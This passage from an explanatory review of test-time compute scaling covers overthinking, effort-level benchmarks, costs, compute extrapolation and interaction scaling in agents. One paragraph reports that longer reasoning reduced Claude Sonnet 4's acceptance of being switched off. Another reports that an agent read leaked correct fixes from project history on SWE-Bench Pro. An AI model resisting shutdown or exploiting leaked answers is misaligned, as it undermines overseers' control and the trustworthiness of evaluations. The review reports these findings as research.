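Gema and colleagues tested in two ways for what they call "inverse scaling", a fall in accuracy with more compute. In one set-up they asked the model for more or less reasoning. In the other they didn't request a particular length, but sampled five responses per question and sorted them by length. With five distracting statements in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest. Asking R1 for longer reasoning caused no such drop, so the extra length may be a result of the model's confusion rather than its cause, as with s1's long chains. Opus 4's decline is better evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because it appeared in both set-ups.

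In another test, models predicted students' grades from data about their habits. Hours of study correlated with the real grades at 0.73, far more than sleep or stress did. The longer Opus 4 reasoned, the more its predictions followed sleep and stress instead. Adding a few examples with real grades to the prompt largely fixed this, so the model had been making plausible guesses because it lacked information.

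Longer reasoning also changed some of the models' answers about themselves. As reasoning length increased, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%, while the share for OpenAI's o3 rose from 72% to 76%.

Gema and colleagues built their tasks to provoke failures, and the same models kept their accuracy on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks. When the distractions were Python code, o3 even improved with more reasoning. The results show that longer thinking can do harm, but they don't measure how often this happens in normal use.

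The pattern did not end with the models of 2025. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), longer responses were less accurate for every model and benchmark once the prompt contained misleading material. That experiment also sorted responses by length, so it has the same weakness. Tests from November 2026 change the effort setting directly:

| Test | Gains from higher effort | Losses from higher effort |
|---|---|---|
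| *CaveBench* (2026), physical reasoning from images | OpenAI's Sol, 59.5% to 74.0% | Gemini, 15.5% to 8.0% |
| *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) | Five of six models, by 2.7 to 5.7 points | Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 3.7 points |
| *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), tasks it labels "physics-wrong" | Claude 5.5 models, steeply | None clear, but Sonnet 4.5, Gemma and Muse did not climb |

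Gemini's correct answers on *CaveBench* fell from 31 to 16 out of 200, a larger drop than chance would usually produce. The results for single types of apparatus are much weaker evidence, because each type had only ten episodes. Sol's fall from 70% to 50% on one type is a difference of two episodes.

The clearest recent case of harm comes from the teammate test, where all six models handled conflict worse when they reasoned more. Across the models, scores fell on 46 tasks and rose on 20, a split that would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tries. More reasoning also raised their scores for taking the initiative by 8.4 points on average. These experiments show that a higher effort setting can still make a current model worse at something, even while its overall score rises. None of them repeats the fruit-counting questions, so they don't show whether the newest models still fail those.

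### Tasks that higher effort loses

Sun and colleagues compared results task by task for eight models, each run at several effort levels on AIME, GPQA Diamond and two agent benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (89 command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (44 of its software problems). Average scores usually rose with effort. But on Terminal-Bench, every model failed at its highest effort level on at least one task it had solved at its lowest. At xhigh effort, GPT-5.6-sol solved five tasks it had failed at high effort but failed eight it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

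Each agent task ran only once per level, so a task can appear lost at the higher level by chance. If a model solves a task half the time at both levels, it will succeed at the lower level and fail at the higher one in a quarter of comparisons, and do the reverse in another quarter. Across 26 such tasks, about 13 results would change on average, as many as changed for GPT-5.6-sol. If gains and losses are equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to five happens 58% of the time.

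For a better test, Sun and colleagues used published runs on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs per task at each level. They counted a task as solved if at least one run passed. From high to xhigh, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks it had not solved before and lost 12 that it had. This is also well within chance, since a split at least that uneven would occur 36% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. Four runs reduce the role of luck on some tasks but not on all. A task with a 20% chance of success per run at both levels would still count as lost in 24% of comparisons. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the losses occurred at "rates comparable to chance" and do not treat them as evidence of lower success rates.

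Small dips at the upper effort levels are therefore mostly weak evidence of overthinking. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on company data, draws the same conclusion from its own results. The GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in effort, while other models' dips were under two points and within the margin of error.

The biggest drop in the study by Sun and colleagues is too large to dismiss this way, but it came with a little reasoning and disappeared with more. Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, solved 28 of the 44 SWE-Bench Pro problems with reasoning off, 8 at low effort and 29 at maximum effort. On Terminal-Bench, it also did worse at low effort than with reasoning off.

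Some of the gains were misleading too. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment contained each project's history, which could include the correct fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of problems at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh.

| GPT-5.6-sol on SWE-Bench Pro | Low | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| With the project history | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| Without it, and with restricted web access | 59.1% | 59.1% |

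One model's entire 16-point gain disappeared in the corrected environment, but Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash still gained 16 and 18 points there from low to maximum effort.

### Paying for effort

Higher effort costs more even on tasks that don't need it. Among the SWE-Bench Pro problems that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh, as the average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. In the most extreme case, a model's highest level cost 42 times as much as its lowest on tasks it always solved. Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money. On one set of tasks, the smaller GPT-5.6-luna made four times as many calls with no reasoning as at low effort and cost 4.6 times as much.

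A user could start at low effort and try again at the highest level only if an external check rejects the result. Part of the benefit comes simply from having a second attempt, so Sun and colleagues estimated from the DeepSWE runs what different pairs of attempts would achieve. These are the figures for GPT-5.6-sol, with a second attempt only after a failure:

| First attempt, second attempt | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
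|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 59.6% | $1.69 |
| Low, xhigh | 76.8% | $3.80 |
| Xhigh, xhigh | 79.9% | $6.04 |

Starting at low effort loses about three points and cuts the cost by more than a third, but it requires a reliable check, such as a good test suite. When the models had to choose an effort level from the task description alone, they did not consistently do better than random choice.

### A test with no quick answer

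Stock prediction offers no such check, and the available information may be of little use in predicting the outcome. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google rank 100 US stocks on 241 trading days in 2024. The models saw numerical data, news, or news with the company names removed. A simulated portfolio bought the ten highest-ranked stocks, bet against the ten lowest-ranked and held each position for five days. Chen and Wang compared returns, after trading costs, at low reasoning with those at the least reasoning each model allowed.

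The experiment tested three models on three kinds of input, giving nine comparisons. Low reasoning did better in six and worse in three, but all nine 95% confidence intervals included zero. The largest estimated gain was 0.06 percentage points a day, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.20. That interval is wide enough to include a valuable gain or a serious loss, so the experiment found no reliable benefit but did not rule one out.

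The comparison was also a weak test of reasoning for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. At low effort, the model used about 371,000 reasoning tokens over roughly 4,000 requests, or about 92 per batch of 25 stocks. DeepSeek's model used far more and was the only one Chen and Wang tested at four effort levels.

Repeated runs gave three sets of predictions for 48 of the trading days. With names removed from the news, low reasoning reduced the daily return of DeepSeek's portfolio by an average of 0.09 points, with a loss in all three sets. The interval, −0.16 to −0.02, excludes zero. On the same inputs, the differences for OpenAI's model were +0.06, −0.07 and −0.02, so someone who ran it once could have concluded that reasoning helped. DeepSeek's loss is harder to attribute to random variation between runs, but the repeated runs cover less than a quarter of the trading days. Over the full year, the estimate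 for the same model and input was a small gain.

### Compute extrapolation

Overthinking is a separate question from whether a model can use more compute than it had in training. Tillman (*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, 2026) calls continued gains beyond the training range "compute extrapolation". A single huge training task shouldn't define that range, because a model learns little from one task. Tillman therefore sets the upper limit, N, so that 99% of all training compute goes to tasks that use at most N each.

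The percentage refers to compute, not the number of tasks. If 99% of tasks use 10,000 tokens and 1% use a million, the long tasks use half of all the tokens. N is then a million, even though long tasks are rare.

Two numbers describe what happens beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the actual gain beyond N with the gain one would expect from the curve below N. If f is that fitted curve and C is the compute per task, the slope is

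p = (actual performance at C − f(N)) / (f(C) − f(N))

A slope of 1 means performance continues along the old curve, and a slope of 0 means extra compute doesn't improve performance. Tillman measures compute in FLOPs, but tokens make a simpler example, here with invented scores. Suppose N is 100,000 tokens, accuracy there is 60%, and below N accuracy rose by 20 points for every tenfold increase in tokens.

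| Tokens | Multiple of N | Expected from f | Actual | Slope p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 60% | 60% | – |
| 200,000 | 2 | 66% | 65% | 0.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 80% | 70% | 0.50 |
| 2,000,000 | 20 | 86% | 72% | 0.46 |
| 4,000,000 | 40 | 92% | 72% | 0.37 |

At ten times N, the model improves half as much as its earlier curve would have predicted. Accuracy stops rising at 20 times N, or two million tokens.

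Tillman thinks o1 and R1 could not use compute beyond their training maximum, and that labs began to master extrapolation beyond it only within the past year, perhaps only in some domains. Evidence from open models is consistent with the first claim. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled its length limit during training, so the old limit had been limiting its accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with a 4,000-token cap, and it gained little from a larger allowance. The models that Setlur and colleagues tested levelled off by 16,000 tokens.

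The claim about later systems is much harder to check, because outsiders don't know how developers distributed compute over training tasks. If a model still improves at two million tokens, it may be extrapolating to 20 times its N, or the developer may have trained it on tasks of that size. A plateau is just as ambiguous. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance levelled off past some number of tokens in every release period it covers, but without knowing N, nobody can express that ceiling as a multiple of it. Tillman conjectures that many ceilings are very high, from 1,000 to a million times N, or don't exist.

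### Training a model to keep searching

Setlur and colleagues tried to produce extrapolation deliberately. They reasoned that a chain stays useful if the model keeps proposing answers, checking them and trying again, which amounts to repeated sampling with a check inside one chain. If each independent proposal has a 10% chance of being right and the model can recognise a correct one, the model will fail 35% of the time after 10 proposals and 12% after 20.

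Setlur and colleagues tested the role of checking on Llama 3.2 3B. In the Countdown game, a player combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, and checking an equation is much easier than finding one. Models trained on this game with limits of roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens kept improving at 8 to 16 times those limits. On multiplication of long numbers, where the model rarely checked its work, 16 times the compute improved accuracy by 2% at most. When the researchers taught the model to check its multiplications before RL, it also improved beyond its training limit on this task, which is good evidence that checking made the difference.

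RL encourages this search partly by penalizing wrong answers. When a rollout stops at a wrong answer, the update also lowers the probability of the token that ends the response. Some of that probability shifts to tokens that continue it, such as "Wait" followed by another check. When Setlur and colleagues removed the updates from wrong rollouts, the number of attempts per response stopped growing and performance fell. Training a model to copy finished chains, as s1 did, doesn't push it to continue in this way.

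The length limit in training also needs care, because a limit of 4,000 tokens penalised long searches before they could succeed, while starting at 16,000 made training less effective than starting at 8,000. The final recipe, e3, begins with easy problems at 8,000 tokens and moves to harder ones at 16,000. It raised Qwen3-1.7B from 35.5% to 43.8% on the 2025 AIME, and the model kept improving up to 32,000 tokens. N is at most 16,000 here, so the ceiling is at least 32,000/16,000, or 2. That is modest, but s1's method of adding "Wait" did clearly worse on the same model.

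### Summaries and several copies

Even a model that searches well can't continue once its chain of thought fills the context window. In *Argo-Bench*, all 65 runs that exhausted the context window came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which had the shortest window.

A system can get around this by having the model summarise its work when the window is nearly full, then removing the old text so the model continues from the summary. With a window of 200,000 tokens and summaries of 10,000, a million tokens of reasoning would take about five summaries. Summarising would also save compute. In the 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, the last token of an unbroken million-token chain would take nearly four times as many FLOPs as the last token in a full 200,000-token window.

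Summaries lose detail. If a summary leaves out why an approach failed, the model may try it again, and if it records a mistaken result as settled, all later steps may build on the error. A model can learn to write better summaries if RL training includes them, because a rollout then succeeds only when the summary keeps what later steps need. Tillman expects better context management to raise both the ceiling and the slope of the scaling curve.

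Several copies of a model can also share a task, each with its own context window. Four copies with 200,000 tokens each can hold 800,000 in total, though each sees only its own part and whatever the others report. Unlike in independent sampling, the copies work on different pieces, and their results have to be combined. This approach suits a proof that splits into separate lemmas better than one where every step depends on the last. The immediate benefit may only be speed. OpenAI's Ultra setting for GPT-5.6 divides work among four subagents, and Raschka expected it to score about the same on benchmarks as the "max" setting but answer sooner.

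## Why acting might add something that thinking cannot

An agent with a web browser can look up facts that its model never learned. Taking more steps in an environment might therefore keep improving performance after longer chains of thought have stopped helping. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposed these extra steps as a separate kind of test-time scaling. Its first author, Junhong Shen, did not write the chess study. *Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) used information theory to argue why this kind of scaling should work.

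### What counts as interaction scaling

Shen and colleagues describe a task as a sequence of steps. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t, such as the current web page, and chooses an action from everything it has seen and done so far:

a_t ~ π( · | o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_t)

Here π is the agent's policy, which gives a probability to each possible action. The attempt ends when the agent chooses to stop or reaches the horizon h, the maximum number of steps. The agent takes h_stop steps, where h_stop ≤ h. The reward is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails.

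Interaction scaling means letting the agent take more steps within one attempt, with the model's weights unchanged. Raising the step limit h doesn't by itself make the agent take more steps. An agent that always stops after 6 steps does the same thing whether h is 10 or 30, so it also needs a prompt or training that leads it to continue when that is useful.

An agent can use more compute in other ways too. The number of tokens it generates is roughly

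tokens ≈ m · h_stop · n · k

where m is the number of independent attempts, n the number of candidate actions it writes at each step and k the number of tokens per candidate. Suppose an agent makes one attempt of 6 steps, with one candidate of 500 tokens at each step.

| What doubles | Tokens generated | Observations available to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,000 | 6 |
| Tokens per step | 6,000 | 6 |
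| Candidate actions per step | 6,000 | 6 |
| Independent attempts | 6,000 | 6 in each attempt |
| Steps | 6,000 | 12 |

When the agent writes several candidate actions, the software picks only one to carry out, so the agent sees no more of the environment than if it had written only one. Two independent attempts collect 12 observations between them, but neither can use what the other found. Only extra steps let the agent base a later action on more observations. In Shen and colleagues' example of booking a hotel, an agent that reasons at length about one hotel may never learn that the next page lists a better one.

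### The argument from information

Li and Shi start from the premise that thinking and sampling are both "internal". Every token in a longer chain of thought or an additional sample comes from the same frozen weights and the same prompt.

Their next premise is that processing can't add information about the correct answer. Information theory measures what one quantity reveals about another in bits. If a lock has 1,000 equally likely codes, someone who wants to open it lacks log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits. Learning that the code is even supplies one of them. The data-processing inequality states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then

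I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about the other on average. Editing a blurred photograph can make a number plate easier to read, but it can't recover a digit that left no trace in the image.

Li and Shi apply this to a model that reviews its own draft. Let A* be the correct answer, Θ the weights, X the prompt, A the draft and R the review. Then

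I(A*; R) ≤ I(A*; (Θ, X))

so the review can't hold more information about the correct answer than the weights and prompt already did. Sampling adds randomness, but the random choices have nothing to do with the answer. Best-of-N has a further limit, because it can only return a candidate that the model happened to write.

An observation, such as the result of running the draft program, is different because it depends partly on the world. Li and Shi write it as E = g(A, world). Together, the review and the observation can contain more information about A* than the weights and prompt do, so interaction can exceed a limit that holds for thinking and sampling.

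The conclusion says "can", because some observations add nothing. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) defines the gain from an observation o, for an agent that already has the history s, as

I(Y; o | s) = H(Y | s) − H(Y | s, o)

where Y is the answer and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. The gain is zero if the history already determines what the observation will be, or if the observation has no bearing on the answer.

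### Grounding and coverage

Only some feedback on a draft is an observation in this sense. Li and Shi call feedback grounded when it comes from an instrument that measures the draft's actual form or behaviour. Examples include a test runner, a search engine, and a layout engine that gives the position of every element on a page. Feedback is ungrounded when it is only a model's opinion, as when a model rereads its own code and criticises it. A different model's opinion is harder to classify, because its weights may contain facts that the first model's weights lack.

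Grounded feedback helps only if the instrument can detect what is wrong, which Li and Shi call the coverage principle. A linter checks the real source code without running it, so it misses errors that appear only when the program runs. A screenshot of a slide cuts off any text that runs past the edge, so a model judging the screenshot never receives that text.

The same holds for the score an experimenter uses to measure improvement. A vision model rated 14 of 15 figures perfect from screenshots, while a measurement of the layout found only 3 without defects. The model's checklist covered the figures' content but not their layout, which explains part of the gap. An experiment that used only this checklist would still have missed most of the benefit of fixing the layout.

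### A lock, a number and a bug

Suppose a lock opens with one of 1,000 codes, chosen at random, and the agent has no hint. Thinking gives it no reason to prefer any code, so a single guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, whether the agent thinks for ten tokens or ten million.

If the agent can try codes but sees only whether the lock opened, each failure rules out one code, and the agent needs about 500 trials on average. If a display also shows whether the right code is higher or lower, the agent can try the middle of the remaining range each time. This method covers 2^h − 1 codes in h trials, so ten trials, which cover 1,023 codes, are always enough.

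| Trials allowed | Chance of opening, open or closed only | Chance of opening, higher or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| 9 | 0.9% | 51.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 100% |
| 100 | 10% | 100% |
| 500 | 50% | 100% |

The agent needs 10 bits of information. Its first trial yields about 0.01 bits with the plain lock and about 1 bit with the display. With the plain lock, the success rate rises in proportion to the number of trials, while with the display it roughly doubles with each trial until it reaches 100%. So there is no reason to expect interaction to follow the same scaling curve in all environments.

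In the lock example, almost all of the advantage of one long attempt over many short ones comes from feedback that guides the next trial. On the plain lock, 500 independent attempts of one random trial each succeed 39% of the time, compared with 50% for one attempt with 500 trials. With the display, ten independent attempts of one trial each succeed 1% of the time, while one attempt with ten trials always succeeds.

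Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) worked out a more general version in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. Their agent must find a hidden sequence of L steps, each with S options, so there are S^L possible sequences. Ten options and three steps give 1,000, as with the lock. They proved bounds on how a measure of the problem's difficulty grows under different kinds of feedback.

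| Feedback on each try | Difficulty grows as | For S = 10, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is right | S^L | 1,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S · L | 30 |
| The correction of the first wrong step | L | 3 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

The last column shows orders of magnitude, not exact numbers of tries.

Factoring a stated number is the opposite case, because the prompt "factor 8,051" already determines the answer and no observation can add information. A model can work out that 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. A number with several hundred digits also fully determines its factors, but finding them may take far more computation than the model can do. A calculator or a factoring program would help with the computation, though it wouldn't supply any missing fact.

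A bug usually falls between the two. The code and the language's rules often determine what the program will do, so a model could deduce the result. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) tested whether agents could judge if two proposed fixes were equivalent without running either. When a prompt required the agents to state their premises and trace the execution step by step, they were right on 93% of fixes written by other agents.

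For such programs, running the code mainly saves computation. A model would need ten million tokens to trace a loop of a million iterations at ten tokens each, while a computer can run a simple loop of that length in under a second. Running the code adds information when the result depends on something the model hasn't seen, such as the installed version of a library or a remote server's reply.

In practice, running code doesn't always save agents anything. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two commercial coding agents 200 real bugs each. The agents fixed 69.75% when they could run the projects' tests freely and 68.5% when they were told not to run them and the software the projects needed was missing, a difference that chance could easily explain. For one of the agents, Claude Code, the ban cut token use by more than half. Agents under the ban could still interact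 with the projects by searching and reading files, so the experiment doesn't show that thinking alone would have been enough.

Coverage explains part of this result. In 81% to 100% of the cases where the commercial agents failed to fix a bug, their patches passed the agents' own checks but failed the official tests. An agent that misunderstands a bug may well choose tests based on the same misunderstanding.

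### What a limited reasoner can work out

Factoring also shows the main weakness of the argument. In information theory, a number and its factors contain the same information, because the theory ignores the computation needed to get from one to the other. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that counts only the information an observer with limited computational ability can use. Computation can increase this quantity, which the data-processing inequality rules out for ordinary information.

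*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of gains made with little or no outside data. Mathematicians derive new theorems from axioms, and the game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, starting from little more than the rules. Limited information therefore does not necessarily limit performance, and a model whose accuracy stops rising as it thinks longer may be failing to use the information it already has.

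*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) argues the opposite, that longer internal reasoning amounts to "more compression, not more grounding". It says that each step works from the output of the previous one, so information can only be lost. But an ordinary chain of thought keeps the original question in the context, so the model can go back to it at any step. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, make the more careful claim that the inequality sets a limit but does not show which method will get close to it.

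Li and Shi accept that the inequality limits information, not quality, and they offer their experiments as the real evidence. But they also call the gap between interaction and sampling on their coding tasks "information-theoretic". That goes too far when the prompt fully specifies what the program must do, because the tests then reveal only what the model could in principle have deduced. The argument holds for facts that are in neither the weights nor the prompt. For everything else, interaction is better than thinking only if it is more efficient.

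### Verifiers and extra tokens

The distinction between internal and external compute is also less clear than Li and Shi make it. They count sampling as internal, but best-of-N with a real test suite as the judge brings in test results. Choosing one of 128 samples takes at most log₂ 128, or 7, bits of information, and those bits only select among programs the model has already written. In interaction, a failed test can give the model the input, the expected output and the actual output, which it can use to write a program it would otherwise have been very unlikely to produce. The plain lock and the lock with a display differ in the same way. So the useful distinction is whether an observation affects what the model writes next.

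Another objection is that an agent with more steps also does more thinking, since it usually reasons before each action. If it succeeds more often, the extra thinking may be the reason. Comparing methods at the same total number of tokens would address this, but the result depends on which tokens are counted. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the context and the model rereads the whole context every time. It reads 55,000 tokens over 10 steps and 465,000 over 30. Systems can avoid much of this repeated work by storing earlier computations, but a comparison that counts only generated tokens still makes interaction look more efficient than it is.

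Long contexts can also make a model reason worse. *PACE* (2026) points out that one argument for using a single agent rather than several, based on the data-processing inequality, assumes that they don't.

A more direct test keeps the step and removes what the agent learned from it. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) tried this with error messages. In all 9 cases where the message stayed visible, the agent moved on without repeating the error. In all 9 where the researchers hid it, the agent ran another command and got the same error. The sample is tiny, and the test covers only the next action, not whether the agent finished its task. But it shows that the content of the observation mattered, not just the extra turn.

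### Costly steps and simulated ones

A model can abandon a bad idea in its chain of thought after using only a few tokens, but an agent can't take back an email and may not be able to restore a deleted record. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, add that an agent uses resources on each interaction before it's clear whether the result will be useful. Some interactions, such as running a chemical reaction, also take a fixed amount of time regardless of computing power.

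An agent could avoid these drawbacks by simulating its environment with a world model, which predicts the results of actions. If the predictions are perfect, taking the real action adds no information, and the only reason left to interact is to save the computation that prediction requires. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models trained to make such predictions across seven kinds of agent task, along with a benchmark that compares their predictions with real observations.

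Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, show how badly a simulation can mislead. They had a language model simulate ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. An agent succeeded on 97% of tasks in the simulation, but when the researchers replayed the same actions in the real game, only 3% succeeded. In one case the agent used the command "put", which the real game doesn't support. The simulator reported that the object was in place, and everything that followed in the simulation was consistent with that mistake.

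A better simulator, built from 40 recorded runs of the real game, kept track of the game's state and could look up evidence in the recordings. The agent succeeded on 88% of tasks in this simulator, and 85% of its action sequences also worked in the real game, close to the 93% it achieved when playing the real game directly. On the harder Qwen benchmark, which a judge model scores from 0 to 100, the best simulators in the study scored only about 65 for terminals and 60 for web pages.

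Training on more experience helps where the environment follows strict rules. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 40,000 recorded ALFWorld runs, and it then predicted the exact next state 99.9% of the time. For WebShop, a simulated online shop with far more varied content, accuracy was 79% after training on 70,000 runs. A good simulator is consistent with the information argument, because its knowledge of the environment came from real steps that other agents had taken earlier. The interaction is used to train the simulator instead of taking place during the task.

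Agents also have to use a simulator sensibly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that many agents seldom consulted one when they could. Agents that did consult one often simulated only one possible future, or trusted their own reasoning over the simulator's prediction.

A compromise is to simulate risky actions but look up facts in the real environment. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) let their simulator read real files and records without changing them. This also prevents parallel attempts in a shared system from interfering with each other, as when one deletes a record that another needs. The simulated attempts helped the agent choose which plan to carry out for real. On customer-service, app and office tasks, the chosen plans' success rate was on average 40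 percentage points higher than with a simulator that could not look anything up.

They also proved why it helps to look things up one at a time. Suppose a customer record names an account, the account names a policy, and the policy names the exception that decides the case. With D lookups in the chain and K possibilities at each, an agent that reads each result before choosing the next lookup needs at most D + 1 reads. An agent that must choose all its lookups in advance needs at least

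(1 − δ − 1/β) · K^D

reads, where δ is the acceptable error rate and β is the length of the answer in bits. With three lookups, ten possibilities at each, a 10% error rate and a 10-bit answer, that means 4 reads against at least 800. The proof concerns simulators, but the reasoning applies to any agent that has to follow such a chain, and it favours more steps in one attempt over a large set of lookups fixed in advance.

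### When more steps should help

More steps should help most when the environment contains information the agent needs and can't deduce, such as a shop's current stock or the files of an unfamiliar project. When the agent already has all the information it needs, as in factoring, a step can only replace thinking, and is worth taking only if it uses less compute than the thinking it replaces.

The feedback also has to help the agent choose its next action. In the analysis by Xu, Nie and colleagues, random text as feedback leaves the problem infinitely difficult, however many steps the agent takes. Their guarantees for more useful feedback require that the feedback doesn't systematically favour a wrong hypothesis over the true one, and that the agent can tell which hypotheses the feedback contradicts.

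Longer interaction helps only if the agent can try again after a mistake. With unlimited tries, the agent would always open the lock with the display by the tenth. If the lock jams after five wrong codes, the agent opens it 3.1% of the time, and a longer horizon does not change that.

The agent must also be able to use what it sees. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) divides this ability into choosing informative actions and updating beliefs from the results. An agent trying to open the lock can fail at either one. If it tries 000, 001, 002 and so on, the display reads "higher" after every wrong guess, and the agent needs about 500 trials on average despite the better feedback. If it chooses well but forgets the results, it loses track of which combinations are still possible.

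Forgetting is a practical problem because observations quickly fill a context window. The web agents that Shen and colleagues tested could see all their past actions but only the three most recent observations. That would be enough for the lock, because an agent that tried 500 and then 750 can infer that the display had read "higher". Knowing that an agent clicked a link reveals much less about what else was on the page.

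## Acting against thinking at the same budget

An extra step can give an agent new information, but it also uses tokens that could have gone to thinking. A fair test therefore gives one model the same token budget each time and varies how the model divides it between acting and thinking. Shen and colleagues did this on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of websites: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a map.

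### Checking again before stopping

Shen and colleagues ran their agent on Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. At each step, the agent received the current page, wrote a short chain of thought and chose one action, such as a click. They picked 62 tasks at random and allowed 30 steps for each, although most WebArena tasks need only about 6. Over three runs, the agent succeeded on 23.8% of tasks on average. Without the chain of thought, it succeeded on 14.8%, so some thinking before each action helped.

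They then added compute in three ways. To get more interaction, they waited until the agent declared a task finished, then told it to look at the page again and either confirm its answer or carry on. They repeated this several times with different wording. To get more thinking, they borrowed s1's method and made the agent extend its reasoning up to four times at each step, with phrases such as "Wait, let me think deeper." For sampling, they had the agent write 3, 5 or 7 candidate actions at each step and carried out the most common one.

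For a given number of tokens per attempt, re-checking did best and reached at least 28%, while longer thinking levelled off near 26%. Voting gained least, although it used the most tokens. The agent changed its action after about 25% of re-checks but only about 15% of forced waits, and most changes after a wait only reordered subtasks.

Too many re-checks lowered success again, because the agent replaced right answers with wrong ones. On some sets of tasks, including the map tasks, re-checking made results worse.

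Shen and colleagues also tried each method once, alone and in combination:

| Method, used once | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 23.8% |
| Longer thinking | 24.8% |
| Voting on actions | 25.0% |
| Checking again | 26.1% |
| Checking again and longer thinking | 26.3% |
| Checking again and voting | 27.4% |

Voting added 1.2 points whether or not the agent also checked again, while longer thinking added almost nothing to a re-check.

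### How much this comparison can show

Each of the 62 tasks accounts for 1.6 percentage points. The rise from 23.8% to 28% is therefore equivalent to fewer than three tasks, and the gap between re-checking and longer thinking to little more than one. The standard error of a 28% success rate on 62 tasks is √(0.28 × 0.72 / 62), or about 6 points. Running everything three times averages out some of the agent's randomness but doesn't enlarge the sample of tasks. Part of the error cancels when methods are compared, because every method was tested on the same tasks. Even so, if three tasks had changed from failure to success and none the other way, a split that uneven would occur by chance a quarter of the time.

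The re-check prompt also adds thinking. In one case, the agent opened an address book, saw the right address and declared success. Asked to check, it noticed that the task was to change the address, and did so. It could have noticed this by rereading the task. In another case, it kept its estimate of a 30-minute drive because that seemed plausible for normal traffic, without looking anything up. The timing also differs. Re-checking adds tokens when the agent is about to stop, whereas forced waits add them at every step, including the obvious ones. A control in which the agent reconsiders at the end but can't act any further would separate these effects.

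Gemma 3 is also a poor model for testing long thinking, because Google did not train it to reason at length. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an agent built on Google's Gemini, which can use a thinking budget, improved from about 24.3% to 32.5% on WebArena-Lite, a 165-task version of the benchmark, when that budget rose from 256 to 8,192 tokens. That eight-point gain is larger than any Shen and colleagues got from re-checking, though the experiment did not compare more thinking with more steps.

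### Spending where the decision is in doubt

Voting may have done badly for Shen and colleagues because it uses as much compute to fill in a form as to choose which page to search. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on WebArena-Lite and on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on real websites. At each step the agent wrote N candidate actions, and another model grouped those that meant the same thing. The first four rows below use a plain vote. In the last two, N is 5 and an "arbiter", a further call to the agent's own model, picks the action after reading the page and the candidates.

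| Method | WebArena-Lite | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Vote among 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Vote among 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| Vote among 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |
| Arbiter at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| Arbiter at contested steps only | 47.9% | 405,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |

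On WebArena-Lite, using nearly ten times the tokens added 4.4 points, and doubling them again gave no further gain. On the real websites, voting made the agent worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that votes on the longer tasks split among actions that were worded differently but meant much the same.

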